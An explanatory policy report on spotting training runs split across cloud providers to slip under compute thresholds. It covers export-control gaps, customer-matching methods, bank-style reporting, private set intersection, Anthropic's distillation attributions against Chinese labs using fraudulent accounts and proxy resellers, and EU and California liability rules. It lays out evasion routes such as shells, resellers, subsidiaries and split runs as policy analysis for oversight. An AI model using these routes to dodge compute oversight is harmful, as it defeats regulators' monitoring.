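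According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers computing power provided through an intermediary "to or for" a restricted company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says it also applies when a permitted customer uses the chips to train a model for a restricted company.

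To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a chip seller must collect information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data centre won't or can't answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. This information could also help detect split runs, because a few companies supply most advanced chips and one seller might learn about customers at several competing data centres. But the rule requires sellers only to screen their own sales, not to search the information for split runs.

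The rule has two large gaps for this purpose. It doesn't cover customers from most countries, including the United States and nearly all of the EU, no matter how much they train. It also doesn't cover chips in American data centres, because those chips were never exported.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, and then issued the rule without one. BIS replies, in effect, that it already had part of the power, since a 2023 rule barred exports of chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. If passed, the Act would remove much of this doubt. Tan also raises a practical problem, citing government auditors who found that BIS was already struggling to enforce its controls on physical chips.

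### Recognising the same customer twice

To add up Birch's three workloads, a central body would need some detail that was the same in all three customer files. The 2024 proposal called for several details that could match, and providers' login records could supply others.

| Detail | What a match would suggest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name | One company opened both accounts | Related companies have different names |
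| Beneficial owner | One person owns both customers | Usually depends on what the customer declares |
| Ultimate parent | Both customers belong to one group | Requires company records from several countries |
| Payment source | One account pays both bills | A reseller's account pays for many unrelated customers |
| Devices and IP addresses | The same people manage both accounts | Contractors and shared offices cause false matches |
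| Postal address | Both customers work from one place | Thousands of companies can share a registration agent's address |

No single detail is reliable, but two accounts that share a payment source, a device and an address are unlikely to be unrelated.

Matching names alone fails for both innocent and dishonest reasons. A shell company has little business of its own, but it appears in the provider's records under its own name, not its owner's. A reseller is the provider's actual customer and may be the only one who knows who is using the chips. A foreign subsidiary is a separate legal entity, often with its own directors and bank account.

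US export controls have had the same problem. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive controlled goods, and for years the restrictions covered only the companies on the list, so a subsidiary with a different name escaped them. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) reports that less than two months later, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended the change until November 2026.

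Asking for the beneficial owner solves the shell company problem if the answer is honest, but it works less well for large corporate groups. The 2024 proposal, like US banking rules, defined beneficial owners as individuals who owned at least 25% of the customer or substantially controlled it. A big company with many shareholders may have no 25% owner, and two of its subsidiaries could truthfully name different managers as the people in control. The ultimate parent is a better detail to record for such customers, and the November rule uses it.

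Checking who owns a customer also doesn't show whom the customer is working for. In the Alder example, a contractor opened the account for the third worker. Alder didn't own the contractor, so even a perfect ownership check would have identified only the contractor's shareholders. A provider would have to ask on whose behalf the customer was renting the chips.

Providers also have few independent records to check customers' answers against. A 2021 law created a US register of beneficial owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it.

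### How banks deal with the same problem

American banks, the model for Egan and Heim's scheme, work under a set of duties that Congress has built up since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970:

1. **Reports of large sums.** A bank reports every cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN.
2. **Aggregation.** If a bank knows that several cash transactions on one day are by or on behalf of the same person, it adds them up, even when they took place at different branches.
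3. **A ban on structuring.** Breaking up transactions to avoid the report is a crime in itself, even if the money is clean.
4. **Suspicious-activity reports.** A bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more that it suspects of involving crime or of being designed to avoid the rules. It may not tell the customer, and customers can't sue it for reporting.
5. **Protected sharing.** Banks that register with FinCEN may exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing without being liable for it.

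Suppose someone pays $4,000 in cash into each of three branches of one bank on the same day. If the bank knows that the deposits are for the same person, it must add them up and report $12,000. If the branches belong to three different banks, each bank sees only one $4,000 deposit. Only a suspicious teller, an exchange of information between the banks, or an analyst at FinCEN would connect the deposits. Applied to cloud providers, the aggregation rule would therefore have caught a developer with three accounts at one provider, but not Birch, who used three providers. To catch Birch, a regulator would need the equivalent of the last two duties, or a central body that adds up the records.

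The ban on structuring depends on intent. In 1994, the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year. Prosecutors still have to prove that the person meant to avoid the report. A similar ban for computing would rightly exempt a company that split its run because it was short of electricity, but a prosecutor would need emails or witnesses to distinguish that company from one that split its run to evade the rule. Export law already forbids transactions meant to evade its controls. This should cover attempts to get around the November rule, but not attempts to evade a compute threshold in another law.

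In the 2023 fiscal year, FinCEN received about 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.6 million of suspicious activity. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018 and found that a median of 4% of their suspicious-activity reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The banks would like lighter rules, and their figure doesn't count investigators who search the reports without contacting the bank. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency say that in more than 80% of the cases they recommend for prosecution, the main suspect already appears in bank reports. Most reports prompt no follow-up, but the collection is valuable to investigators who already have a suspect.

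A reporting scheme for computing should produce far fewer reports than the one for banking, because few customers rent hundreds of AI chips, so officials might be able to read every report. In other ways, reporting would work less well for computing. A bank knows exactly how much cash a customer has paid in, but a cloud provider doesn't know how many of the chip-hours it has sold went into one model. Bank staff have also had decades of known laundering cases to learn from. And someone with a large sum of money will usually need a bank eventually, whereas a developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider to report it.

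The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in June 2026, is the nearest thing to a suspicious-activity report for computing. According to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), it would let providers report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. One sponsor, John Moolenaar, said the bill would require companies to verify their users, but reporting would be voluntary, so a provider could choose not to report a large customer it wanted to keep.

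### What providers may legally monitor and share

The bill's sponsors say providers need it because existing law prevents them from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. Under the main statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a cloud provider generally can't volunteer a customer's records to a government agency outside an emergency, but it can give records other than content to another company, including a competitor. Providers might therefore need less new legislation to share records directly with each other than to report to a central government body, though their own contracts and privacy promises could still forbid such sharing.

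The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not stop private companies from inspecting their own systems. Lu warns that a court may still treat a provider as the government's agent if the provider has no purpose of its own for monitoring customers. Lu also argues that customers can reasonably expect privacy when they encrypt their data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer *confidential computing*, in which the hardware keeps even the provider from reading what a customer is processing.

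Lu separates objective measurements, such as how much computing power a customer used and for how long, from customers' data and from judgements about what a model could do. The government can probably require providers to report the measurements. Forcing providers to open encrypted data could be an unconstitutional search, and forcing them to write decryption tools could violate the First Amendment by compelling speech, since courts can treat computer code as expression. The 2024 proposal was vulnerable because it included questions about a model's capabilities but no method for determining them.

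Bank law supports the same division. The Supreme Court upheld banks' main reporting duties in 1974 and ruled two years later that customers had no constitutional claim to privacy in their bank's records. In 2018, however, it refused to apply that reasoning to long histories of a phone's location. Bills for chip-hours resemble bank records, and providers need them anyway. It is less clear how courts would treat second-by-second sensor readings, especially if a provider collected them only because the government wanted to find hidden training.

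Pooling billing records, as Seferis and Fist propose, is therefore probably constitutional. Competition law is a more immediate difficulty. Cloud providers are rivals, and a shared list of who rents how many chips, and from whom, would help them divide up customers or keep prices high. Banks face less of this risk because they share suspicions about particular people rather than whole customer lists. A central body that received the lists and returned only warnings would reduce the risk. Congress could also exempt this sharing from antitrust law, as it did in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyberattacks.

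Foreign law could also prevent an American provider from bringing together customer details, even if a US rule made it collect the same details everywhere. The EU's data protection law doesn't protect companies' details as such, but beneficial owners are people, so a provider in Ireland needs a legal ground for sending their names to the US government. An order from a US agency isn't enough without an international agreement or some other ground in EU law. China requires companies to get official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies.

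Banks have run into these limits as well. Five Dutch banks built a joint system to look for money laundering in their customers' disguised payment records, but began winding it down in 2024 because a new EU law restricted such pooling. In Singapore, by contrast, six large banks have been able to share details of suspicious customers since April 2024 on a platform run by the central bank. One of the platform's main targets is the misuse of companies to hide who is behind a payment. The banks share details only when a customer shows warning signs. This is probably the better model for cloud providers, since the workloads that Seferis and Fist's first algorithm flags could serve as the signs.

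### Matching customers without revealing them

Seferis and Fist would replace legal names with identifiers. If these were hashes of companies' registration numbers, anyone could identify the companies by hashing every number in the public register and comparing the results.

A cryptographic technique called *private set intersection* avoids this. In one common version, two providers find their shared customers as follows:

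1. Each provider uses the same public function to turn every customer's identifier into a large number, h.
2. The first provider picks a secret number a, raises each h to the power a, and sends the results to the second. The second does the same with its own secret, b.
3. Each provider raises the numbers it received to the power of its own secret. Both routes give the same answer, because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ.
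4. The providers compare the final numbers. Two that match belong to the same customer.

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime, so recovering h is impractical. Each provider learns which customers they have in common and the length of the list, but nothing else about the other customers.

For Birch, the providers would then need to add up the computation. Google released software in 2019 that matches two lists in this way and totals a figure attached to the matching entries, without showing which entries matched. A compute threshold requires a separate total for each customer, so the method would need changes. More simply, a central body could hold the totals under code numbers and ask for a name only when a total passed the threshold. Everyone would have to trust that body, but it would see far less than one with full customer files.

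Both methods find only exact matches, so if Birch's three files name three different parents, the central body won't add up the workloads, even if the cryptography works perfectly.

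## Tracing operators behind many accounts and subsidiaries

When customer files don't match, an investigator has to start from what the accounts do, who pays for them and who benefits, and work back to the operator. Investigators have done this in two recent cases. The AI company Anthropic traced thousands of fraudulent accounts to Chinese laboratories, and reporters and officials worked out which Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Neither Anthropic's reports nor the coverage of the data centres describes anyone catching a hidden split training run.

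### Anthropic's distillation cases

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven.

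| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days |
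| SenseTime | not accused | no total |

The February figures add up to about 16.5 million, which fits Anthropic's total of more than 16 million. The Alibaba figures are harder to reconcile. In a June letter to a US Senate committee, described in ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the September report's, so the totals can't be added. Both could be right if the campaign grew quickly. The September total would require at least 2.2 million exchanges a day after 5 June, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports.

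The account totals also differ. The letter mentions about 25,000 accounts, while the September report mentions nearly 5,000 in one pool and doesn't give the size of a second pool.

The 28.8 million exchanges, spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, average about 26 per account per day, which a programmer could easily send. Some accounts were busier than that, but most accounts may have looked ordinary on their own, much as each of Birch's workloads was well below the legal threshold.

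### From accounts to laboratories

Anthropic first had to establish that the accounts were connected. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. In the Alibaba case, the accounts all used the same fixed instruction, and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that this allowed Anthropic to treat them as one coordinated effort.

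Coordination between accounts can show that they have a common operator without identifying it. To name the laboratories, Anthropic relied mainly on metadata, the information that accompanies a request. It says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it used metadata and evidence from the technical infrastructure, then compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms.

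Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half the campaign's traffic switched to it within 24 hours. Such a quick change across many accounts suggests a single operator, but it is weak evidence that the operator was MiniMax, because anyone copying Claude would want answers from the newest version.

### How sure Anthropic was, and how others replied

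Anthropic attributed each campaign with "high confidence", but its February post doesn't define the phrase or give an error rate. The post describes the types of evidence without publishing the underlying records. For a network of deceptive dating apps, also in the September report, Anthropic lists web domains and an IP address that outsiders can look up, but it lists nothing comparable for the distillation cases. Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold the records, since they could identify individuals or help the laboratories avoid detection next time, but without them outsiders can't check the attributions.

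Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the laboratories it accuses and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls, which it has long supported. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* adds that cheaper rivals could undercut the company as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

Two days before Anthropic's September report, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, it names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list. This overlap supports Anthropic's accusations, but it may not be independent evidence, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. The agencies were more cautious about the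 Chinese government, describing it only as "likely" to be aware of the activity, according to Caixin Global (2026).

The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported that none of the three laboratories named in February had responded publicly at the time of publication. In September, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not reply when NDTV Profit contacted them outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had "no factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them.

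Other critics questioned whether distillation is wrong. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian called the June accusation against Alibaba an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors and said the whole industry uses distillation. Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusations alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These are reasonable objections to Anthropic's moral position, but they aren't evidence about who ran the accounts.

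### What carries over to rented chips

Cloud providers have much of the same account information as Anthropic, and they could exchange it with each other, as Anthropic did with other companies. But some of Anthropic's best evidence, such as Alibaba's fixed instruction, came from the content of requests, and a provider that rents out chips would normally have no equivalent.

Fraudulent chatbot accounts are also much easier to replace than rented clusters. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Renting 780 H100s for three months usually involves a contract, a credit check and a large payment. Investigators of a split run would therefore have fewer accounts to compare, but much more paperwork on each.

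MiniMax's reaction to the new Claude model suggests another test. If maintenance stopped one of Birch's workers and the GPUs at the other two providers went idle soon after, that would be good evidence that all three belonged to one run, especially if it happened repeatedly. The test depends on workers waiting for one another, so it wouldn't work for Decoupled DiLoCo. Nobody appears to have tried it on a real run.

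The biggest difference is that proof of common control doesn't justify adding up the computation of several clusters. Anthropic could add up the exchanges from a group of accounts once it knew that one laboratory controlled them, but a company that controls three clusters may be training three unrelated models.

### Chinese companies in foreign data centres

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. The article relies on two people with direct knowledge of the matter and is reprinted in the Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and operated. The practice grew after April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China.

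Ownership mattered because US export rules did not yet cover renting chips. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that supplying advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China required a licence. A Biden-era rule would have covered rentals, but the Trump administration dropped it in 2025.

In an earlier, much smaller case, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Asia Times. The Journal said they did not appear to have broken any law. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) dates the trip to March 2025 and says the Malaysian government was checking the story. If each server had eight chips as fast as an H100, the engineers had enough computing power to reach the European threshold in under three months.

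#### ByteDance, Aolani and Nscale

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal described a far larger arrangement in Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aolani Cloud would own and operate 36,000 B200 chips supplied by the server maker Aivres, and ByteDance would use them. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in less than six days.

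The Journal's information came from people familiar with the arrangements and from company registers, which showed that Aolani had a holding company in the Cayman Islands. The registers helped establish who owned Aolani, but not who was paying for its expansion. Aolani had about $100 million of hardware, and the new cluster would cost around $2.5 billion. If ByteDance were providing the money, it might have more influence over the cluster than an ordinary tenant. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that Aolani told the Journal its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim on them. Nvidia had no objection to the deal, and ByteDance was not on the US Entity List.

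ByteDance planned to use the cluster both for research and for serving customers outside China.

In the clearest example of a subsidiary signing, the British cloud company Nscale rented more than 2,000 Nvidia B200s in Norway to Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale was preparing to sell shares in the United States, but its filings did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document named Spring only as a significant customer. Anyone who wanted to know who was using the chips had to look up Spring's owner, which takes minutes if the register is public and lists the owner.

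Nscale has since made more such deals, which are at different stages. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that ByteDance leases capacity in Iceland as well as Norway, and that Tencent plans to use about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) credits the story to the Financial Times and its sources, and labels it a rumour.

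#### Megaspeed and Alibaba

The hardest case to untangle is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. Bloomberg calculated from trade records that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* says Megaspeed rented much of this hardware to Alibaba.

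The New York Times reported in November 2026 that some of the chips were in a YTL data centre in Johor, Malaysia. *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* summarises the allegation that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix ran them on Alibaba's behalf. Apex, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. If this account is right, someone who checked the building would have found YTL, whose customer file would probably have listed Speedmatrix. YTL calls the allegations speculative and unsubstantiated.

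Officials had powers that reporters lack. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. In 2024, US authorities opened an investigation into whether Megaspeed had sent restricted chips to China.
2. In May 2025, they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
3. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive.
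4. In November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List.

The listing notice, however, does not say that any diversion took place. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. The Justice Department has an open criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous".

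#### Which arrangements were lawful

Renting foreign-owned chips to ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent was generally lawful under US export rules before 19 November 2026, as long as the chips had reached their owners legally. Moving restricted chips into China without a licence was illegal. The Decoder cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek had trained on thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips, which would clearly break those rules.

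Arrangements as large as ByteDance's in Malaysia and Norway now exceed the limit in the remote-access rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies to use a 90-day transition period to determine whether existing arrangements need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the same rule requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. A lease that was lawful in March 2026 does not become evidence of evasion just because the law changed in November.

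### Grading the evidence

Evidence of *shared control* indicates that the same people direct several accounts or companies. Evidence of *common benefit* indicates that the same company receives the results, even if others run the accounts. *Mere association* means that two parties have something in common, such as a supplier or an address.

| Type of evidence | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
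| Technical traces | Metadata matching Moonshot's senior staff | Shared control |
| Technical traces | Several laboratories' requests in one pool of accounts | Mere association |
| Payments | Shared payment methods in the DeepSeek case | Shared control, unless a reseller paid |
| Payments | Spring's payments to Nscale | Common benefit |
| Corporate records | ByteDance's ownership of Spring | Shared control |
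| Corporate records | Apex's arrangement with Speedmatrix | Mere association, unless the terms show more |
| Insiders | Accounts of ByteDance's deal with Aolani | Common benefit |

Large payments don't prove that a customer controls a company. A customer that provides 73% of Nscale's revenue has a lot of bargaining power, but Nscale still owns the chips and can rent them to someone else when the lease ends.

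Corporate records are reliable about formal ownership but can be a poor guide to who runs a company. The Straits Times reports that Alice Huang was a director of Megaspeed from March to November 2023. Yet officials interviewed Huang as its chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says Huang left that August. An investigator who relied on the list of current directors would have missed Huang.

Insiders were the only source for the most important claim, that the leased chips were training language models. Leases, registers and trade records show who had the chips, but not what the chips were used for. But readers can't judge an anonymous source's motives or knowledge. The Financial Times' sources said DeepSeek was training in China on chips it had acquired before the export bans, while The Information reported that it was using smuggled ones. Both could be true of different chips, but the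 two articles give very different impressions of whether DeepSeek had obeyed the law.

None of this evidence links sites to a single training run. ByteDance, for example, has leased or arranged to lease chips in Malaysia, Norway and Iceland, but published reports do not show that any two of those sites were used for the same model.

### False attribution

Resellers are the most common reason for linking the wrong accounts. The effect of a matching detail depends on how often it would occur by chance:

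new odds = old odds × P(match if same operator) / P(match if different operators).

Suppose an investigator puts the odds that two accounts have the same operator at 1 to 1,000, then finds that they share a payment card. If half of all pairs with the same operator share a card, but only one in 1,000 other pairs do, the match multiplies the odds by 500, so they become 1 to 2. If a shared login address multiplied them by 500 again, they would reach 250 to 1, which looks close to proof.

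Now suppose both accounts came through a reseller that pays with its own card and logs in from its own servers. Even unrelated customers of that reseller would share those details, so each match multiplies the odds by 1, leaving them at 1 to 1,000. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an investigator has to identify resellers before counting matches.

Anthropic found that some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several laboratories used the same proxy services (companies that resell access to Claude). In February, Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Attributing all the traffic in such a network to its biggest user would blame that user for other people's activity.

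Treating a reseller of rented chips as a single customer could lead to the false detection of a large training run. If a reseller has 15 clients who each use 10^24 FLOP to train their own model, its account shows 1.5 × 10^25. That is above the European threshold of 10^25, though each model used only a tenth of that amount. A central body that pooled providers' records would need the reseller's client list before attributing the total to one customer.

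The content of a request can also mislead investigators about who controls an account. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' questions to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a person for analysis. An investigator who looked only at the footage would have concluded that this customer was using Claude, but the customer thought the model was Moonshot's Kimi, and Moonshot controlled the connection. A similar problem arises when a contractor trains a model for a client, because the data may point to the client while the account and the engineers belong to the contractor.

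A company can benefit from an account without running it. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and it may never have controlled the accounts involved. MiniMax, by contrast, allegedly set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. Anthropic notes that the service sells access to American models but not to MiniMax's own. That may be a clue to the service's purpose, but it is weak evidence of who owns it, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it linked the service to MiniMax.

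Ownership is also disputed in the Megaspeed case. The Straits Times describes MSFusion, one of the listed companies, as a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, but MSFusion says it has no shareholding link with Megaspeed and that Alice Huang never held a position there. The companies' nationalities are uncertain too. The US notice places three of the seven in Malaysia, while the Malaysian trade ministry recognises only two as Malaysian.

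Share registers could settle part of this dispute, though they wouldn't rule out control by other means. Meanwhile, the ministry has said it will advise Malaysian data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. If MSFusion is telling the truth, it could lose access to data centres because of a connection that doesn't exist.

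## Who is legally responsible for a shared training run

Legal responsibility for a split run depends on whom a statute places under a duty, so proving who controlled each part is not enough to establish it. The two main laws with compute thresholds assign that duty differently. The EU's AI Act adds up the computation that went into a model and places the duty on whoever puts the model on the market, so someone will usually be responsible even when several companies share a run. Under California's SB 53, the duty depends on how much computing power a particular person used, so a shared run may leave no one responsible.

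### What the EU counts

The 10^25 FLOP threshold in Article 51 applies to "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training". "Its" refers to the model, so the number of companies that supplied the chips doesn't affect whether the model meets the threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what computation companies should count. As a general rule, all computation that contributes to the model's abilities counts. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

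| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Testing the model |
| Generating training data that isn't public, including data later discarded | Generating training data that is public |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merged, averaged or used as a starting point | Training the stronger model in distillation |
| Any other computation that directly changes the parameters | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |

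The rule on averaging also fits DiLoCo, though the Commission may have been thinking of developers who merge finished models. Each DiLoCo worker's computation would count even without that rule, because it changes the shared parameters.

The rule on generated data matters for reinforcement learning runs like INTELLECT-2. If the model's attempts aren't public, the computation that produced them seems to count, even though sensors would probably label it as inference. A regulator who added up only the computation labelled as training could get a total well below the one that counts legally.

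A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The European Commission expects providers to estimate the computation before the main run starts, so notification may be due before training begins. The estimate can be off by 30%. For a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, an honest estimate could therefore be as low as 9.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The provider would then have to track the computation during training and notify the Commission once it saw that the total would cross the threshold.

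Providers can also argue that their model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but they must supply the evidence. The provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have a good case, because the legal test is whether the model matches the most advanced models, and training Grok 4 took about 40 times as much computation. The provider's duties continue unless the Commission accepts the argument.

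### Who counts as the provider

Under Article 3, a provider is a person, company or "other body" that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". Chips are not part of the definition, so a company does not become the provider just by lending or renting out hardware.

A company that has another company develop a model and then releases it is the model's provider. The European Commission says the provider of a model developed for a consortium is usually the coordinator, but may be the consortium itself.

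The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world if their model reaches the EU market, so it covers a model trained in Japan and sold in France. It generally does not cover a model trained in Ireland but sold only in Asia. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there, which gives the Commission someone to contact.

A model can also enter the EU inside another company's product. If a Japanese developer supplies a model to an app maker outside the EU, and the app later goes on sale in Berlin, the Commission treats the developer as the model's provider. The app maker becomes the provider instead if the developer had clearly ruled out use in the EU.

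The earlier Alder example is harder. Alder directed the training, and a foreign subsidiary took over the finished model and released it. Under a literal reading of the definition, neither company is the provider, because Alder didn't release the model under its own name and the subsidiary didn't develop it. The Commission could argue that Alder is the provider because it had already put the model on the market by handing it to the subsidiary, or that the subsidiary is the provider because Alder had developed the model on its behalf. The guidelines don't cover this exact situation.

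### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model and fine the provider. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

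Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request information from the model's provider, but not from the cloud companies that hosted the training run. The Commission therefore needs a good idea of who the provider is before it can demand documents, even though the cloud companies' billing records might be the best way to identify the provider. In competition cases, by contrast, it can question any company and search offices.

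### California's two definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *frontier model* as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a *frontier developer* as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train it.

Under SB 53, whether a model is a frontier model depends on the total compute used to train it, but whether a person is a frontier developer depends on how much of that compute the person used. Read literally, these definitions could allow a shared run to produce a frontier model that has no frontier developer. A court might avoid that result by treating a joint venture as one person, since SB 53 doesn't define "person" and requires courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes.

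The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the European guidelines, the statute doesn't mention generating training data, so it is less clear whether the computation used for that counts.

Affiliates are companies that control one another or are under common control. They matter only in the definition of a *large* frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and only they face the act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents.

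The California Legislature provided for adding up affiliates' revenue but not their computing power, and a court might conclude that it left out computing power deliberately.

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic risks. If no company in a shared run is a frontier developer, only California's general employment law protects their employees.

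California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year thereafter. It must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. That would be a good opportunity to address shared runs.

### Four companies under both laws

Suppose four invented companies train one model together: Cedar in France, Dogwood and Elm in California, and Fir in Japan. Each supplies 3 × 10^24 FLOP, totaling 1.2 × 10^25. Under the assumptions in the Commission's H100 example, each company would need about 700 H100s for 100 days. They release the model in Europe under the name of their joint project, Copse.

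The model is above the European threshold, although each company supplied less than a third of that amount. It reaches only 12% of California's threshold, so SB 53 places no duties on anyone. To see how SB 53 would treat sharing, suppose each company supplied ten times as much. The total would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold, but no company would have used more than 3 × 10^25.

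| Who took part | Likely provider in the EU (1.2 × 10^25) | Likely frontier developer in California (1.2 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent companies | Copse or its coordinator (guidelines) | Copse, if it counts as a "person"; otherwise perhaps nobody (interpretation) |
| Four subsidiaries of one parent | The parent, if it releases the model (text) | The parent, if their computing counts as its own (interpretation) |
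| A coordinator that owns no chips | The coordinator (guidelines) | Probably the coordinator (interpretation) |
| Volunteers with no coordinator | Unclear (interpretation) | Probably nobody (interpretation) |

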